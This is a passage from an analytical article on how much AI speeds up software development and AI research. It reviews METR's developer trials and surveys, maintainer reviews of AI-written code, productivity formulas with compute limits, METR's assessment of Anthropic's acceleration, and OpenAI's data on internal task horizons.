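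It is hard to say how far off the estimates are. The first trial showed that developers can badly overestimate how much time AI saves them, so AI might have saved less time on the missing tasks than they expected. An outside reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. That supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the average, though 12% is still modest. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

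### Measuring without taking AI away

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) examined records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that they completed the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have otherwise. The paper treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, because people give AI the tasks it does well and do the rest themselves.

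Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to quickly build a data dashboard that the project hardly needs.

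The answers may still be too high. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although METR was measuring a slowdown among the developers in its trial at about that time. METR's employees, who knew about the gap between developers' estimates and the measured effect, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. Only two had public work that METR could check, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

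The latest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), was a pilot published on November 30. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. Since everyone had AI and the same task, nobody could hold back tasks or drop out to avoid working without AI. But the pilot compares two models on a single task, so it does not show how much either helps compared with no AI.

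### How both 2025 results could be true

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the first trial, has a time horizon of about an hour. The trial's tasks took two hours on average, so one might have expected the model to save time on many of them. To investigate, METR had the model attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects by itself. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each.

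According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the model's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. The success curve for a one-hour horizon predicts about 43% for tasks of this length, so the model did roughly as well as METR's benchmark suggested. But METR's researchers read 15 of the attempts and found none that a project could accept without changes. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation, and many had formatting errors. The researchers estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for the attempts that had passed the tests.

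These estimates are rough, but they suggest how the time saved by using AI can be lost. If a developer needs 78 minutes to do the task alone and 42 to repair the AI's version, AI saves time only if writing the prompt, waiting and finding the faults take less than 36 minutes. METR's researchers could look for faults by comparing each attempt with a finished human solution, which a developer working on a new task doesn't have.

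A larger study found the same gap between passing tests and meeting a project's standards. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes, along with human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. Even after adjusting for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests.

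The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that broke other parts of the project or did not solve the problem. But each model had only one attempt and no feedback, so some of these faults might have been easy to fix. Newer models had higher approval rates. These rates seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that had led the field at release. The study is therefore stronger evidence that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is at a given time than that they overstate how fast it is improving.

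Familiarity with the code is also part of the explanation. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to the code, and on METR's own code newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same applied here, a task that takes a maintainer 78 minutes would take a newcomer at least six and a half hours, and the model should have passed the tests at most 13% of the time. It passed 38% of the time, with a confidence interval from 19% to 57%. The tasks were therefore probably not that much harder for the AI than METR's own, although METR had picked tasks with good tests, and those tasks may have been unusually clear. Familiarity probably mattered more by making the developers fast, since someone who already knows the solution may need less time to type it than to explain it to an AI.

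Reliability matters too, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. In METR's benchmark a failure only lowers the score, but in real work a developer has to notice and fix it. Becker suggests that AI might have to be correct 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without much checking. That range is a guess, but on the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model reaches 95% success only on tasks of about three minutes.

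Finally, the benchmark tests an AI working alone, while the developers in the trial worked with one. METR puts considerable effort and computing into getting good results from the models it tests, and Cursor may have gotten less out of the same models. Sharing work between an AI and a person also takes extra time that a benchmark of separate tasks can't measure. If an AI writes the first part of a feature and the developer has to write the second, the developer must first understand the AI's code, so it can be quicker for the developer to write both parts.

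## Whether faster coding speeds up AI research

Coding is only part of AI research. Researchers also choose questions, design experiments, wait for results and work out what they mean. If coding takes up a share $f$ of research time and becomes $s$ times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose coding takes half of the time spent on AI research. If coding took 19% longer, as in METR's first developer trial, research would run at 0.91 times its original speed. The 18% time saving among returning developers in the second trial would raise the speed to 1.10 times the original. A coder 30 times as fast would raise it to 1.94 times, and instant coding to only 2 times, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

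AI 2027 estimates a much larger effect from a superhuman coder. It gives a progress multiplier of about five, meaning that AI research would advance about five times as fast with AI help as without it. With a coder 30 times as fast, the formula gives five only if coding is about 83% of the work. Kwa (2026), who models the same question for Anthropic, asked people what share they found reasonable, and the median answer was roughly half.

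The authors' figure is a judgment about what a company could do with a huge workforce of fast coders. In the scenario, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of its model, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because other bottlenecks remain and each extra coder adds less. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the authors count as half of AI progress, so a multiplier of five makes overall progress only three times as fast.

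### Cheap code changes the research

The formula assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of coding and other work. But researchers work differently when code is cheap. They can try an idea that they would otherwise have argued about, or run five quick experiments instead of planning one carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In Kwa's model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of

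$$U = \big[f\,s^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-f)\big]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

When $\sigma$ is 0, the mix is fixed and this is the formula above. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, $U$ approaches $s^f$. With coding at half of the work, the results are:

| Change in coding | Fixed mix ($\sigma = 0$) | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks take 19% longer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Tasks take 18% less time | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
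| Coding is 30 times as fast | 1.94 | 2.86 | 5.48 |

Substitution hardly matters for effects as small as those in the developer trials, but for a superhuman coder it makes the difference between a multiplier of about two and one of more than five, before allowing for limited computing power.

Some evidence suggests that the mix does change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. If the mix were fixed and coding were half of the work, code output could at most double, because the other half would take as long as before. Kwa calculates that an eightfold increase means researchers got about 2.8 times as much done. This estimate barely changes for any $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 2, because a lower $\sigma$ means that coding must have sped up more to produce that much code, but also that the extra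 code is worth less.

The new code may be less valuable than the old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." AI may write more lines to do the same thing. Kwa roughly corrects for this using METR's first developer trial, assumes that AI helps most with low-stakes code, and gets a speedup of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers also have AI write code they would never have bothered to write themselves. For example, someone at METR might redo a project's entire statistical method to check one result. Kwa's best guess for coding agents alone is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the model and its conclusion.

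### The limit set by computing power

Faster researchers still need computer chips to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research and development is proportional to

$$(\text{speed of researchers})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power})^{0.45}$$

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as fast makes research and development only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research and development requires researchers who are 3.5 times as fast, and a fivefold speedup requires researchers who are about 19 times as fast. On this estimate, even the 5.48 in the table shrinks to about 2.5. A superhuman coder could ease the limit set by computing power somewhat, for instance by catching bugs before an expensive run or making experiments more efficient, but a fivefold speedup probably also requires AI to help with the research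 that isn't coding.

The exponents are guesses, and nobody has measured how well more labor can make up for scarce chips at an AI company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect at least some speedup but list computing power among the factors that could reduce it. They recommend that companies track how they divide their computing power and how researchers spend their time, which would help estimate the numbers in these formulas.

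### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure whether a company's AI is improving faster and then ask why. METR tried to do this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They didn't try the unreleased models. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work but did not pay METR.

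The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all the evidence, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

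With models from every developer included, the speedup was only a factor of 1.4. Anthropic's speedup may look larger because its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. These explanations have opposite implications for how much Anthropic's progress has really sped up.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck on progress. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this could change soon.

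Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has to take the attribution to AI largely on METR's word. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

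Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

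If the attribution is right, AI must be doing more for research than the fixed-mix formula allows. If better algorithms normally account for half of progress, they must improve 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI caused only 80% of the increase, AI alone would make algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast. But if coding is half of the work and the mix of work stays the same, even instant coding could only double the pace.

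In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must work to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' time and chips, and if the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Because good ideas get harder to find as research advances, Cotra thinks the figure might now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The agreement is only weak support, because Cotra's figure depends on assumed exponents and METR's own trial showed how far people can misjudge their speedup.

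### A jump or a faster pace

The benchmark scores might also have jumped once instead of starting to rise faster. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a new family of Anthropic models, apparently larger than its Opus models. A larger model can score much higher without any change in the pace of research, and later models don't automatically repeat the gain. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. The later Claude Opus 4.7 scored close to the old trend. If AI had already been making Anthropic's research much faster, one might have expected Opus 4.7 to benefit too.

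A jump alone does not easily explain the results once the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump could explain the results for the public models, but points out that the internal models kept improving steeply after Mythos. Including the internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump at Mythos followed by faster growth fits METR's graph well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph this way and found that the new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if researchers needed ten weeks to get much benefit from Mythos. Both figures are inside METR's confidence interval, so the disagreement is mainly about causes and timing. dprkay guesses that progress ran about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. METR ruled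 out faster growth in training compute, but dprkay thinks this might still leave room for a single large increase in compute. Hiring may also have helped, since two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it as a major factor.

Even if AI did cause most of the acceleration, that acceleration might not be self-sustaining. The AI Futures Project quickly brought its forecasts forward in response to the assessment, and Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research fully, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, even with a fixed supply of chips, until it produces superintelligence.

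The second conclusion depends on a feedback loop in which better AIs do more research, which produces better AIs. Progress keeps accelerating only if each turn of the loop gains more than it loses to scarce chips and harder problems. Davidson thinks the assessment shows that a modest improvement in AI can add a great deal of research work. A doubling of progress while computing power grew at a steady rate also counts against the view that scarce chips cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra labor. But chips could still become the bottleneck slightly later, as the supply of labor keeps growing. Davidson is unsure whether progress would keep accelerating, but expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast even without the loop.

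### Weaker results on research tasks

METR's estimate relies on an index of benchmarks, and METR warns that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. Most benchmarks of AI research ability also test software engineering, as Chan and colleagues point out, and few test how well AI chooses what to study. The largest measured gains are therefore in the work that AI already does best.

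METR's November 20 update included some research tasks that need judgment, alongside the tasks on which time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are more relevant to research than another coding score would be, though two kinds of task can't represent all research judgment.

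AI has done better on at least one other kind of judgment, predicting which of two research ideas will perform better on benchmarks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems did this more accurately than human experts in some cases. Choosing between two ideas is easier than thinking of a good one, but it is part of deciding which experiments to run.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, gives data on the work of the company's own researchers. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that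 runs a trained model. Some of the hardest work for AI at OpenAI is therefore coding that a superhuman coder would have to be able to do.

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI reports that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but says overall progress would probably not keep pace with those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. The same post, published in September, announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," able to do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

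### Benchmark horizons and real work

Naam uses the OpenAI data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. Naam cites the 33-fold gap between benchmark and internal horizons for the same models, and a larger gap between OpenAI's internal horizon and the benchmark horizon of the best models available on September 1. Benchmark scores imply that these models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

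Critics say the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons, and METR's direct measurements give some support to this. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6's 63 minutes in February 2026, it would reach about four hours by September, much less than 26.7 hours. A new model family could have beaten the trend, but if four hours is more accurate, the gap shrinks from 133-fold to about 20-fold.

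Much of the remaining gap could arise because OpenAI measures task length by the time it takes researchers who know their code, while METR measures it by the time it takes newcomers. At the ratio METR found between newcomers' and insiders' times on its own projects, a four-hour benchmark horizon would equal 13 to 48 minutes of an insider's time. That makes Naam's figure less surprising, but it is still just as relevant to how much real work AI can take over.

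Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible as stated. If 15% are, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Neither impossible tasks nor a constant difference in timing explains why the internal horizon grew slowly. A change in the tasks might, since OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex work, and the success rate on delegated tasks can stay flat as agents improve if the tasks also get harder.

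Finally, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's data can't rule that out, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures on how often its agents succeed at real tasks of different lengths.
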